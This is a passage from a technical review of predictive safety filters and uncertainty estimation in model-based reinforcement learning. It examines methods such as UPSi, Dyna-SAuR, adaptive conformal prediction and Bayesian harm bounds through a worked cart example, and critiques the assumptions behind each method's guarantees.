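Most predictive safety filters use Gaussian processes or equations from physics, which require a lot of prior knowledge. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues used a probabilistic ensemble instead in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024). In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026), Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues object that this filter does not account for model exploitation, in which the search for a plan can settle on one that looks safe only because of a model error.

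Their own filter, UPSi, assumes that the real system follows

$$x' = \mu(x,u) + L(x,u)\,w, \qquad \|w\|^2 \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mu$ is the average next state and $L$ scales the noise $w$. The limit on the noise matters, because with unlimited Gaussian noise no reachable set would be finite.

Each of the ensemble's $E$ networks predicts a mean $\mu_e$ and a variance $\Sigma_e$. Following a rollout method from earlier work by the same group, UPSi combines them into

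$$\bar\Sigma = \left(\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\Sigma_e^{-1}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\Sigma\,\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\Sigma_e^{-1}\mu_e, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}(\mu_e-\bar\mu)(\mu_e-\bar\mu)^\top.$$

The first quantity estimates the aleatoric variance. The second is an average prediction that gives more weight to networks that expect less noise. The third measures how far the networks disagree, which stands for epistemic variance. UPSi then computes the aleatoric share of the total variance, averaged over the $n$ state variables, and calls a state-action pair certain if

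$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[\bar\Sigma\,(\bar\Sigma+\hat\Sigma)^{-1}\right] \ge \xi.$$

Before its test run, the cart had 5 centimetres of noise and 14 centimetres of disagreement between its five networks, so the ratio was $25/(25+200)$, or 0.11. The test run raised it to about 0.5. Frauenknecht and colleagues used thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9 in their experiments. The ratio would reach 0.9 only if the networks agreed to within 1.7 centimetres, a third of the noise.

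The ratio is easy to tune because it always lies between 0 and 1, but the average can hide dangerous uncertainty about a single variable. With 12 state variables and a threshold of 0.9, an ensemble could pass with almost complete uncertainty in its predictions for one variable if its predictions for the other eleven were certain, since 11/12 is about 0.92. The same could happen with four variables and a threshold of 0.7. A threshold for the least certain variable would prevent this.

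### The tube and Theorem 1

Like the controller of Koller and colleagues, UPSi encloses the possible states at each step in an ellipsoid. The ellipsoids form a tube around the planned trajectory. The centre follows $\bar\mu$. The matrix $P_n$, which describes the ellipsoid's size and shape, follows

$$P_{n+1} = (1+\tau^{-1})\left[(1+\beta^{-1})\,F P_n F^\top + (1+\beta)\,\epsilon\bar\Sigma\right] + (1+\tau)\,e_{\max}^2 I.$$

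Here $F P_n F^\top$ is the spread carried over from the previous step, $\epsilon\bar\Sigma$ is the new noise, and $e_{\max}$ bounds the error of approximating nonlinear dynamics as linear. The positive numbers $\beta$ and $\tau$ enlarge the result so that one ellipsoid contains every combination of the three.

In one dimension, with the best choice of $\beta$ and $\tau$, the widths add up. If the rails can push the cart off course by up to 13 centimetres each second, the tube extends 13 centimetres each way after one second, 39 after three and 130 after ten. Feedback can limit this growth. A controller that halves every deviation within a second keeps the tube from extending more than 26 centimetres each way.

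Every state in the tube has to be certain, along with the action taken there. If the ratio changes by at most $\ell_G$ per unit of distance, it is enough that the ratio at the centre exceeds $\xi$ by $\ell_G$ times the tube's radius. (The printed condition instead requires certainty within $\ell_G$ times the radius of the centre, which covers the whole tube only if $\ell_G$ is at least 1.)

Theorem 1 states that the tube contains every state the real system can reach under the plan. The proof goes step by step. Any state inside one ellipsoid moves to a state inside the next, because the formula allows for the worst combination of carried-over spread, noise and approximation error. The theorem makes three assumptions:

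- Within the certain region, the bias of the model's predictions is negligible.
- Within the certain region, no network underestimates the noise.
- The real dynamics are smooth, with known limits on how fast their slope and noise can change.

The guarantee depends mostly on the first assumption, because the tube's formula has no term for disagreement between the networks. Disagreement only determines whether a plan is allowed. If it is allowed, the theorem assumes that the average prediction is correct. At a threshold of 0.9, the cart's networks may still disagree by 1.7 centimetres, and an error of that size in the same direction every second would add up to 17 centimetres over ten seconds. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that the assumption typically holds if the networks are flexible enough. But an error that all the networks share leaves the ratio close to 1 and puts the whole tube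 in the wrong place.

A correct tube also doesn't ensure that the filter will always find a plan. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove in their supplement that it will, but only under four further assumptions. One is that more data never make the model worse or shrink the certain region. UPSi relies on this when it enlarges the terminal set after each episode by adding states from which it has found a safe plan. If it rains, states that were safe on dry rails stay in the set even if they are no longer safe. The filter therefore still works when the policy changes, but it may fail when the track changes.

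### Tests of UPSi

Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested the theorem on a simulated cart-pole. They ran 100,000 trajectories from one starting state, and all of them stayed inside the predicted tube. At 95% confidence, this rules out an escape rate above 3 in 100,000. But they had made sure the theorem's assumptions held, since the noise was bounded, they knew the constants, and they had trained the ensemble on 30,000 rollouts to make it highly accurate. The experiment therefore supports the derivation but is little evidence that the assumptions hold elsewhere.

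They then added UPSi to MBPO on three simulated tasks: a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone with 12 state variables. Each method ran with eight random seeds. UPSi earned about as much reward as MBPO without a filter and violated the constraints less often during training than the filter of Gronauer and colleagues, especially on the cart-pole and the drone. The paper shows the violations only as curves. It does give counts of the steps at which each filter found no acceptable plan:

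| Task | Filter | Steps without a plan | Share of steps | Actions changed after training | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | UPSi | 11 | 0.04% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 |
| Pendulum | Gronauer and colleagues | 142 | 0.56% | 0–50% | 0.25–0.96 |
| Cart-pole | UPSi | 382 | 0.75% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.7 |
| Cart-pole | Gronauer and colleagues | 3,660 | 7.15% | 0–80% | 0.41–9.1 |
| Drone | UPSi | 430 | 0.42% | 81–100% | 10–26 |
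| Drone | Gronauer and colleagues | 664 | 0.65% | 0–39% | 4.7–37 |

The ranges cover the different seeds. A step without a plan leaves the machine without a checked action, though this is not itself an accident.

UPSi intervened more often and still found a plan more often. Frauenknecht and colleagues think its advantage probably comes from the certainty rule. That is plausible, but the experiments didn't test UPSi without the rule, and the two filters also use different solvers. On the simulated drone, UPSi changed at least four out of five actions, though many of the changes may have been small. It also took 10 seconds or more per decision, during which a real drone would have crashed.

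These tests did not use the filter that the theorem describes. Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified it in several ways and state that this breaks the formal guarantees:

- The tube adds variances instead of widths. For the cart, it would extend 41 centimetres after ten seconds instead of 1.3 metres.
- Only the centre of the tube has to be certain.
- No feedback controller limits the tube's growth.
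- A plan may break a constraint in return for a heavy penalty.

The tube was also narrow, containing 95% of the predicted distribution for the cart-pole, 70% for the pendulum and only 40% for the drone. The drone's low figure is less worrying because it requires all 12 variables to be in range together. For any one variable, such as the roll angle, the drone's tube extends 3.2 standard deviations each way. The pendulum's extends only 1.6, and a Gaussian variable falls outside that range on the dangerous side 6% of the time. The lower number of violations is therefore good evidence that the method works as a heuristic, but not that the theorem's guarantee holds.

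### Learning the filter in advance

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) avoids the long computation before each action by training a neural network to act as the filter. The method, Dyna-SAuR, outputs a boundary for each state that separates allowed from forbidden actions. The machine takes the allowed action closest to the policy's proposal.

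The network's output is a vector $v$ with a length between 0 and 1, and an action $a$ is allowed if

$$w^\top a \ge b, \qquad w = \frac{v}{\|v\|_2}, \qquad b = (2\|v\|_2 - 1)\,\|w\|_1.$$

The direction of $v$ determines which actions remain allowed, and a longer $v$ forbids more of them. If the cart's push ranges from −1 to 1, an output of −0.4 allows every push up to 0.2. An earlier method learned $w$ and $b$ directly, but Dyna-SAuR could not learn a reliable filter that way.

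The filter trains entirely on rollouts of an ensemble. It earns 1 for each step that is both safe and certain. If the rollout enters an unsafe or uncertain state, the filter loses 100 and the rollout ends, so it learns to avoid uncertain states as much as unsafe ones. A small penalty on the length of $v$ discourages it from restricting the policy more than necessary. The policy then trains on the real system with the filter active. The new data enlarge the region where the ensemble is certain, so the next filter can be less strict. The policy also loses reward whenever the filter corrects it, which discourages it from relying on the filter.

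Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten seeds on two simulated tasks: a cart-pole with a goal near the end of its track, and Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables. During training, Dyna-SAuR failed at least 100 times less often than any of the three methods they compared it with, and at most once per seed on the cart-pole. Its reward was at least as high as that of the two safe methods, but lower than that of a method without safety measures.

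The count leaves out the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. They used 30,000 steps for the cart-pole and 4 million for Walker. At 50 steps a second, a real robot would need 22 hours to collect the Walker data. An engineer who already has such data from a running machine can use it, but the method does not make the first runs safe.

Dyna-SAuR has no counterpart to UPSi's Theorem 1. Eisele and colleagues state that safety carries over to the real system only if the model is accurate wherever it is certain. In their tests on two slices through the cart-pole's state space, every prediction the model was certain about had an error below 0.01. This is encouraging for a system with four variables, but they report no such check for Walker.

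### Calibrating the filter with past errors

Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the model's quality. It measures how wrong the model's past predictions were and uses those errors to set a safety margin. Suppose the engineer has recorded the cart's prediction errors in 99 runs that she did not use for training. To miss at most 5% of the time, she takes the 95th smallest error, say 12 centimetres. In general, with $K$ recorded errors and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, she takes the error with rank

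$$r = \lceil (K+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The next error will then be at most 12 centimetres with probability at least 95%. This kind of guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a worse model only leads to a wider margin.

This holds if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It also holds only on average over all situations, so if 5% of the predictions concern wet rails, the margin may be too small for every one of them.

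Errors during learning are not exchangeable. Successive states resemble each other, the policy keeps moving to new places, and each refit changes the model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, therefore use adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the miss rate after every step:

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \delta\,(\alpha^c - e_k).$$

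Here $\alpha^c$ is the target rate, $\delta$ is a step size, and $e_k$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha$, which widens the next margin, and each success narrows it slightly. (The paper's text has the effect on the margin the wrong way round.)

Adding up these updates over $K$ steps shows what the rule promises for dependent data:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k = \alpha^c + \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{K+1}}{\delta K}.$$

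The value of $\alpha$ can't go far outside the range from 0 to 1, because the margin becomes infinite at 0 and disappears at 1. The last term therefore shrinks as the run gets longer. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.05, the share of misses over 1,000 steps is between 2.9% and 7.1%, whatever the data.

This guarantee applies to the whole run, not to the next step. It allows about 50 misses in 1,000 steps, and all of them may occur while the cart is approaching the cliff.

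Zhou and colleagues apply the margin to a control barrier function $h$, which is positive in safe states and must not shrink too fast. For the cart, $h$ could be the distance between the edge and the point where the cart would stop under full braking. If $h$ is now 2 metres and may lose at most 20% per step, it must still be at least 1.6 metres after the next step. An action with a predicted value of 1.7 metres fails the check, because subtracting the margin of 12 centimetres leaves only 1.58 metres.

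They claim to prove that an action that passes the check is safe with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at that step. The proof takes this probability from adaptive conformal prediction, but for dependent data that method guarantees only the long-run share of misses. Their dynamics model is a regression on random Fourier features, which approximates a Gaussian process. The same margin would work with a BNN or an ensemble, but the guarantee would be just as limited.

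### When the filter finds no safe action

In theory, a predictive filter uses the same fallback as the controller of Koller and colleagues. It follows the rest of the last accepted plan, then switches to the controller for the terminal set. In the UPSi tests, the machine followed the old plan, which for the cart-pole had up to 14 actions left. But Frauenknecht and colleagues had enlarged the terminal set by sampling, so they could no longer rely on its controller everywhere in the set. When the old plan ran out, the policy's action went through unfiltered. This keeps a simulation running, but it removes the protection when the filter has failed to find a safe plan for many steps in a row.

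The old plan also becomes less reliable with every step, because it depends on predictions made before the trouble began. If the cart slides on wet rails and the filter fails, the cart will brake with the force planned for dry rails.

RECREG, the framework of Goodall and Belardinelli, always has an action available because it trains a separate backup policy for safety alone. The task policy may act only if the probability of a later violation is below a limit $\epsilon_t$, assuming the backup policy takes control from the next step on. Otherwise the backup policy acts immediately. The limits for all steps must add up to no more than the total risk $\epsilon$ that the engineer accepts. For a 30-second run with a total risk of 1%, each step may use about 0.03%. To approve a single push in simulation at 95% confidence, the engineer would need about 9,000 rollouts without a fall. The safety theorem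 also assumes that the backup policy is safe from every starting state, so an action from the backup policy is not automatically safe.

Dyna-SAuR's boundary always passes through the range of possible actions, so it always allows some action and never reports that it has found no safe one, even in a state where every action leads to a failure. Eisele and colleagues note that Walker reaches such a state when it jumps too high, because nothing it does in the air can then prevent the violation. The filter has to restrict the push-off several steps earlier, when a safe action still exists, and it can do so only if the model predicts the jump correctly.

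## Does the posterior describe the real dynamics?

If the model's uncertainty is too small, a safety filter accepts plans it should reject, a cautious planner counts too few falls, and a certificate overstates how safe the system is. The uncertainty can be too small because the prior or the noise model excludes the real dynamics, because the approximation differs from the exact posterior, or because the system has changed since the engineer collected the data. These faults need different remedies. A more accurate sampler, for instance, won't help if all five networks in a cart's model wrongly assume that friction is the same along the whole track.

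### Two posteriors, two certificates

Wicker and colleagues certified policies for the puck in layout v1 under two approximate posteriors, one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and one from a method they call variational inference.

| Policy | Posterior | Simulated success | Average bound | Share of cells with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Variational | 0.832 | 0.399 | 0.696 |
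| Learned | HMC | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| Certified | Variational | 1.00 | 0.762 | 0.851 |
| Certified | HMC | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |

For the learned policy, the variational posterior gives a bound 1.88 times as high and has 5 to 10 times less epistemic uncertainty. Wicker and colleagues link the two results because variational inference is known to understate uncertainty.

In the simplified cart example, the cart reaches the goal from cell B if it covers between 1.43 and 1.67 metres in the next second. A posterior with a mean of 1.52 metres and a standard deviation of 5 centimetres puts 96% of its probability in that range, so the bound is at most 0.95 after the allowance for noise. If an approximation makes the variance nine times too small, practically all of the probability falls in the range and the bound rises to 0.99. Over ten such steps, with the same track and policy, the first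 posterior would give a bound of 0.62 and the second 0.90.

Overconfidence can also lower a certificate. If the mean were 1.40 metres, the wide posterior would put 27% of its probability in the range and the narrow one 4%. Overconfidence pushes bounds towards 0 or 1 and raises their average when most of the model's mean predictions are safe.

Wicker and colleagues call the variational bound tighter. A tighter bound normally lies closer to the same true value, but these two bounds apply to different models, so the higher one may be wrong about the puck. The comparison also changes more than the amount of uncertainty. According to the paper's appendix, the "variational" posterior is a Gaussian fitted to the weights that ordinary training passes through, as in LAMBDA, and uses no prior over the weights. The two learned policies probably differ as well, because the learning cycle trains each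 one on its own model.

Choosing the policy for its certificate nearly closes the gap, with 0.762 for the variational posterior and 0.789 for HMC. A search can choose actions that leave more room for error. Suppose a slightly stronger push moves the cart's mean distance from 1.52 metres to 1.55, the middle of the range. The wide posterior then puts 98% of its probability inside the range instead of 96%, while the narrow one already had essentially all of its probability there. This makes the policy less sensitive to the choice of posterior, but it doesn't show that either posterior is right. Certifying each policy under the other's posterior would be a more informative test.

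Predictions for the puck would be easy to check directly, because the puck's real equations are linear. In each time step, it moves by 0.35 times its velocity, keeps 93% of that velocity and gains velocity equal to 0.07 times the applied force. Anyone with the code could compare thousands of predictions with the exact answer. The paper plots some ten-step predictions beside the true trajectory, but it does not report how often the true next state lies within either posterior's predicted range.

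### Confidence between clusters of data

Common approximations can fail in a predictable place. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. They first considered mean-field inference, which gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. Take two inputs $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, and a point $r$ on that line closer to the origin than both. They prove that

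$$\operatorname{Var}[f(r)] \le \operatorname{Var}[f(p)] + \operatorname{Var}[f(q)].$$

Suppose the engineer measures position from the middle of the track and has data only around the 2-metre and 8-metre marks. If the standard deviation is 1 centimetre at both marks, it can't exceed 1.4 centimetres anywhere between them, whatever the prior, the data or the training procedure. This uncertainty would therefore give a planner no reason to slow down for a puddle at the 5-metre mark.

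For dropout the limit is stricter, and its proof is short. If dropout leaves the inputs alone, the activations $a_i(x)$ of the hidden units are fixed linear functions of the input. Only the output weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ can vary, and they do so independently, so their variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0, a_i(x))^2 + \operatorname{Var}[b].$$

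Each squared term is a convex function of $x$, so between any two points it never rises above the straight line joining them. The sum is therefore convex too, and the variance between two points can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points. For the cart, this limit is 1 centimetre. An exact posterior can exceed the limit because its weights are correlated, so the effects of two weights can cancel near the data and add up in between.

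Foong and colleagues tested whether exact inference does better by fitting a network with 50 hidden units to two separate clusters of points. HMC was much less certain between the clusters than near them, and so was the Gaussian process that such networks approach as they grow wider. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at the data, so their overconfidence came from the approximation rather than the BNN itself.

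With two hidden layers, both approximations can in theory represent any continuous mean and variance, but Foong and colleagues found that training often ended in similar overconfidence. A shorter study, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), found that the usual training and test splits of standard benchmarks don't reveal the problem. It also found that an older approximation, which treats the network as linear in its weights around their best setting, does far better between clusters of data.

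The theorems don't explain the puck's results, because its network uses sigmoid units, but they do show why inference should be tested away from the data. HMC should be tested too, since it is exact only in the limit of many samples. Wicker and colleagues kept 250 or 500 samples after discarding the first 5 to 25. To check whether such a chain has explored the posterior, one can start several chains from different weights and see whether they agree.

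### When no setting of the weights is right

Even a perfect sampler reproduces whatever the prior and the noise model imply. The standard Gaussian prior from the first section is a poor choice for deep networks. Foong and colleagues calculate that, in a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this prior gives predictions at the origin a standard deviation of about 1,000, whereas normalised data have a standard deviation of 1. A common correction divides the prior variance of each weight by the number of inputs to its layer.

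A prior that is too narrow does more harm. Suppose the cart covers 1.52 metres in one second on the dry half of the track and 1.80 on the wet half, and the engineer records 50 runs on each. If her model assumes uniform friction, with noise of 5 centimetres, the exact posterior centres on 1.66 metres with a standard deviation of about half a centimetre. The prediction is off by 14 centimetres on both halves, or 28 posterior standard deviations. More data from both halves would narrow the posterior around the same wrong value.

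In other cases the posterior never converges. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, give an example that is easily adapted to the cart. One theory predicts that the cart overshoots a mark in 60% of runs, the other predicts 40%, and the real rate is 50%. Each run multiplies or divides the odds between the theories by 1.5, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 100 runs, there is a 48% chance that one of these wrong theories has a posterior probability above 95%. After 10,000 runs, the chance is 94%. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior never stops swinging between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

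Neural networks are flexible enough to avoid such crude errors, and some misspecification is harmless. For example, no setting of the 554 weights in the puck's network reproduces the puck's linear equations exactly, because a finite sum of sigmoids levels off, unlike a straight line. But the difference can be tiny over the range of speeds in the experiment. The noise model is more likely to cause trouble, as in the loose joint example.

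### Compressed states from camera images

In controllers that learn from camera images, such as LAMBDA, one network usually compresses each image into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and another predicts the next latent state rather than the next image. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether ensemble disagreement still indicates error in the recurrent state space model, the most widely used model of this kind.

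They trained it on four simulated tasks, including a two-legged runner and a one-legged hopper, with five random seeds each. They added an ensemble of five networks that predict the next latent state, and started 50-step rollouts from the states on which these networks disagreed least and most. A decoder translated the latent states back into body positions, which they compared with the positions from a simulator that ran the same actions.

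In rollouts from unfamiliar states, the disagreement started high, as it should, but it quickly fell to the level seen from familiar states, while the error in the body positions kept growing. From familiar states, the disagreement stayed low throughout, although the error grew too. The model also overestimated the reward along its rollouts.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the model's predictions drift back to latent states that were common in training. For the cart, a rollout that starts on wet rails would within a few steps look like one on dry rails, where the networks' predictions agree. After training, the common states are mostly those of a successful policy, which would also explain the inflated rewards. By contrast, when an ensemble worked directly on readings of the runner's body, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high,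 so the result doesn't carry over to filters such as UPSi, two of whose developers co-wrote *Biased Dreams*.

The evidence for the attractor is a set of two-dimensional plots, which Berger and colleagues call qualitative. The growing gap between disagreement and error is better supported, since each curve is based on 500 rollouts. But the experiment probably makes the ensemble look better than it is. Its unfamiliar states were the ones on which the networks disagreed most, so it could not include unfamiliar states on which they agreed from the start.

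In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared seventeen uncertainty measures, including dropout and several kinds of ensemble, on four latent dynamics models. In one test, they replaced the actions in a rollout with random ones and recorded how much each measure rose. Across sixteen combinations of model and task, the dropout estimate rose by more than 10% in only four and fell in seven. On a simulated walker, it more than quadrupled with one model and fell by 95% with another. The estimate from an ensemble of latent predictors rose by more than 10% in seven combinations and fell in three.

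Random actions aren't always unfamiliar, because early training data often contain some. A measure that stays level has therefore not necessarily failed, but a fall of 95% is harder to explain this way. The results also show that some standard measures do respond with some models, so an engineer has to test the measure on the model she intends to use.

Wen and colleagues propose a measure of their own, which they call doubt. The model's outputs also encode an amount of evidence $S$ for each transition, and the doubt is

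$$u = \frac{W}{W + S},$$

where $W$ is a constant, for example 2. With 198 units of evidence the doubt is 1%, and with none it is 100%. During training, a penalty lowers $S$ wherever the recorded transitions don't keep it up. Doubt rose in every test with random actions that they report. In another experiment it crossed an alarm threshold before each of 20 falls, which at 95% confidence is compatible with missing up to 14% of them. But doubt measures how familiar a transition is, and nobody has shown that 5% doubt corresponds to any particular error or probability of harm.

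### When the system changes after training

Wen and colleagues also trained an agent to navigate a maze from camera images, then opened a door to a room that had been sealed during training. A useful measure should be higher in the new room than in familiar ones. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a random frame from the new room above a random familiar frame, so guessing scores 0.5. An ensemble of separately trained models scored 0.21, so it usually ranked frames from the new room below familiar ones. The ensemble of latent predictors scored between 0.33 and 0.83, depending on the model, and doubt scored between 0.77 and 0.96.

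The new room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, which is probably why so many measures failed to detect it. High uncertainty also triggered an alarm when the experimenters only repainted a room, which doesn't change how the agent moves. In one run, turning away from a repainted dead end helped the agent reach its goal in 190 steps instead of 362. In other settings, such an alarm could keep a machine from doing its job.

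Even after a good alarm, the posterior still has to be corrected, and exact Bayesian updating can be very slow at this. Suppose the engineer considers two theories, that the track is dry and the cart covers 1.52 metres a second, or that it is wet and the cart covers 1.80. With noise of 5 centimetres, a typical dry run multiplies the odds in favour of the dry track by about 6 million. If it rains after 50 dry runs, it takes 50 wet runs to return the odds to their starting value.

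The engineer can fix this by including the possibility of change in the prior. If she adds a 1% chance of rain before each run, a single wet run moves the odds to about 65,000 to 1 in favour of the wet track. But she has to think of rain in advance, and a BNN with one fixed distribution over its weights includes no hypothesis in which the weights change from one day to the next.

### Recalibration

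An engineer who distrusts the posterior can correct its stated confidence with data that she didn't use for training. Let $F_i$ be the predicted cumulative distribution for the next position in test transition $i$, and $p_i = F_i(x'_i)$ its value at the position that the cart really reached. If the model is calibrated, 10% of the $p_i$ lie below 0.1, 20% below 0.2 and so on. If not, she measures the actual shares in $K$ transitions,

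$$R(p) = \frac{1}{K}\,\#\{i : p_i \le p\},$$

and replaces each prediction $F$ with $R(F)$. Suppose the cart's 90% ranges contain only 70% of the real next positions, and its 98% ranges contain 90%. From then on, she uses the 98% ranges whenever she needs 90% confidence.

This corrects the average over the test data, and a new policy visits different states. If $c(s)$ is the share of correct ranges in situation $s$, and $d_\pi(s)$ the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends there, the share of correct ranges under that policy is

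$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, c(s).$$

Suppose 95% of the test transitions come from dry rails. After recalibration, the 90% ranges might contain 94.7% of the next positions on dry rails and none on wet rails, which is 90% overall. Under a new policy that spends half its time on wet rails, the ranges would contain the next position only 47% of the time.

Recalibration also can't distinguish regions where the model's uncertainty is the same. If a mean-field network has nearly the same uncertainty in the gap between two clusters of data as at the clusters themselves, rescaling widens the predicted ranges in both places, leaving them too wide near the data or too narrow in the gap.

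Recalibration alone therefore doesn't make the safety theorem of As and colleagues apply to a BNN, because the theorem requires all-time calibration. Repeating the correction with fresh data from each new policy helps with ordinary errors, but rare errors need a lot of data. To show at 95% confidence that a range fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 transitions, the engineer needs 2,995 independent transitions without a failure, and she can only get them by running the new policy.

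### What Bayes' rule promises if the truth is in the prior

If the prior does include the real dynamics, Bayes' rule gives a guarantee that holds throughout the learning cycle. Bengio and colleagues consider a finite or countable list of theories, one of which, $i^*$, is true. Each theory $i$ assigns probabilities to whole sequences of observations, so a theory can predict, for example, rain on the third day. Theory $i$ has prior probability $P(i)$ and, after $t$ observations $Z_{1:t}$, posterior probability $P(i \mid Z_{1:t})$.

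The proof follows the inverse of the true theory's posterior, $W_t = 1/P(i^* \mid Z_{1:t})$. When the next observation $z$ arrives, Bayes' rule changes it to

$$W_{t+1} = W_t\,\frac{\sum_j P(j \mid Z_{1:t})\,P_j(z)}{P_{i^*}(z)},$$

where $P_j(z)$ is the probability that theory $j$ gave to $z$. To find the expected value of $W_{t+1}$, one multiplies by the true probability of each observation, $P_{i^*}(z)$, and adds up the results. This cancels the denominator. What remains is an average of the theories' predictions, which adds up to at most 1, and therefore

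$$\mathbb{E}[W_{t+1} \mid Z_{1:t}] \le W_t.$$

Ville's inequality states that a non-negative quantity whose expected value never rises has at most a probability of $\delta$ of ever reaching $1/\delta$ times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 5% chance of rising twentyfold, buying the share and selling at that point would be profitable on average. Since $W_0 = 1/P(i^*)$, it follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

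$$P(i^* \mid Z_{1:t}) \ge \delta\,P(i^*) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

Let $h_i$ be the probability of harm that theory $i$ gives to a proposed action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory is always among those whose posterior is at least $\delta P(i^*)$, so the true risk can't exceed the highest risk in that group:

$$h_{i^*} \le \max\{\,h_i : P(i \mid Z_{1:t}) \ge \delta\,P(i^*)\,\}.$$

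(Their own version uses a slightly larger group, which compares each theory with the more probable ones.)

In the five-network cart example, requiring more confidence loosens the bound. Each network has a prior of 20%, so with $\delta = 5\%$ the group contains every network with a posterior of at least 1%. After the test run, three networks qualify. At 8.2 metres, the slipperiest of these gives the overshooting cart a 1 in 31,600 chance of going over the edge within the second. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% lowers the threshold to 0.02%. The slipperiest of all five networks, with a posterior of 0.12%, then joins the group, and the bound on that chance rises to 2.3%.

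The bound holds for all times and actions at once, so it remains valid despite the optimiser's curse and even when the policy decides which data arrive.

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms that explodes if the reward exceeds a limit. The agent considered 1,024 equally likely reward rules. For 95% confidence, the theory requires keeping every rule with a posterior above about 0.005%. With thresholds close to zero, the safeguard prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With moderate thresholds, it did about as well as a safeguard based on the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. These tests used exact posteriors, and they list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem.

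### Why the bound does not cover a BNN directly

A BNN has a continuous distribution over its weights, so any single setting of them has a prior probability of zero. The guarantee's lower bound on the true setting's posterior probability is then also zero, and the set of theories to consider includes every possible network.

Densities rescue part of the argument. If some setting $w^*$ is exactly right, the same proof applies to the ratio $p(\mathcal{D}_t)/p(\mathcal{D}_t \mid w^*)$, which starts at 1 and whose expected value never rises. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

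$$\frac{p(w^* \mid \mathcal{D}_t)}{p(w^*)} = \frac{p(\mathcal{D}_t \mid w^*)}{p(\mathcal{D}_t)} \ge \delta \quad \text{for all } t.$$

The engineer would therefore keep every network whose likelihood on the data is at least $\delta$ times the average likelihood under the prior, and take the highest risk among them. This requires computing the intractable denominator $p(\mathcal{D}_t)$ and searching 554 dimensions for the riskiest network.

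Even with unlimited computing power, the answer might be useless near the cliff. A Gaussian prior doesn't rule out any setting of the weights, so the networks that fit the dry half of the track will usually include some that predict a disastrous slide on the last two metres. These networks count for little in the posterior average, but a single one can determine the maximum. The theorems for Gaussian processes avoid this with the norm bound $B$, which excludes functions that change too abruptly. A BNN would need a similar limit, and the engineer would have to justify it.

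Bengio and colleagues note that for models with continuous parameters, the posterior converges to the true parameters under certain conditions, including that the data can identify them. Neural networks violate this condition because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. A convergence theorem for BNNs would therefore have to be about predictions rather than weights, and in states without data, the predictions depend on the prior.

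### A test on real machines

Experiments can partly answer this question. An engineer could train a BNN on a real machine, fix the model and the policy, and record the predicted ranges and certificates before running the policy. She would then count how often the real next state falls inside its predicted range, with separate counts for familiar states, states that only the new policy reaches, and states close to danger. An average over all transitions would hide failures in the last two groups.

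Running the test with several posteriors for the same network would help locate the fault. If HMC passes and variational inference fails, the approximation is the cause. If a well-checked HMC posterior also fails, the cause is likely the prior or the noise model. Repeating the runs after a deliberate change, such as wetting the rails, would show whether the uncertainty increases before the cart is in trouble.

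Certificates need to be tested separately. If a certificate gives a 94% success rate and the real rate is 90%, about 260 runs would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance level. But the certified rate is an average over the posterior, so a fair test needs many tracks or machines, chosen from the range that the prior is supposed to describe, with a new model and certificate for each. The runs near the cliff need a net or a soft barrier, because the test can distinguish a good posterior from a bad one only if it includes cases in which the bad one sends the cart over the edge.

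## Do one-step uncertainties add up correctly over a trajectory?

A posterior can be right about every step and still give the wrong probability for a whole run. To extend a one-second prediction to thirty seconds, the engineer has to decide how the model's error in one second relates to its error in the next. If the track is more slippery than her model's best guess, it stays that way for the whole run, so the errors are correlated. Wicker and colleagues draw new weights at every step, which treats the model's errors as independent, and they describe this practice as common in the literature.

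Their backward recursion depends on this choice because it needs a Markov process, in which the future depends only on the current state. If the weights are fixed but unknown, earlier states also help predict the future. For example, a cart that has slid too far three times in a row is probably on a slippery track and will probably slide too far again.

### Errors that accumulate

A system with one unknown number shows how much the choice can matter. (These calculations come from none of the papers, but they need only the rules for adding variances.) Let

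$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \theta, \qquad x_0 = 0,$$

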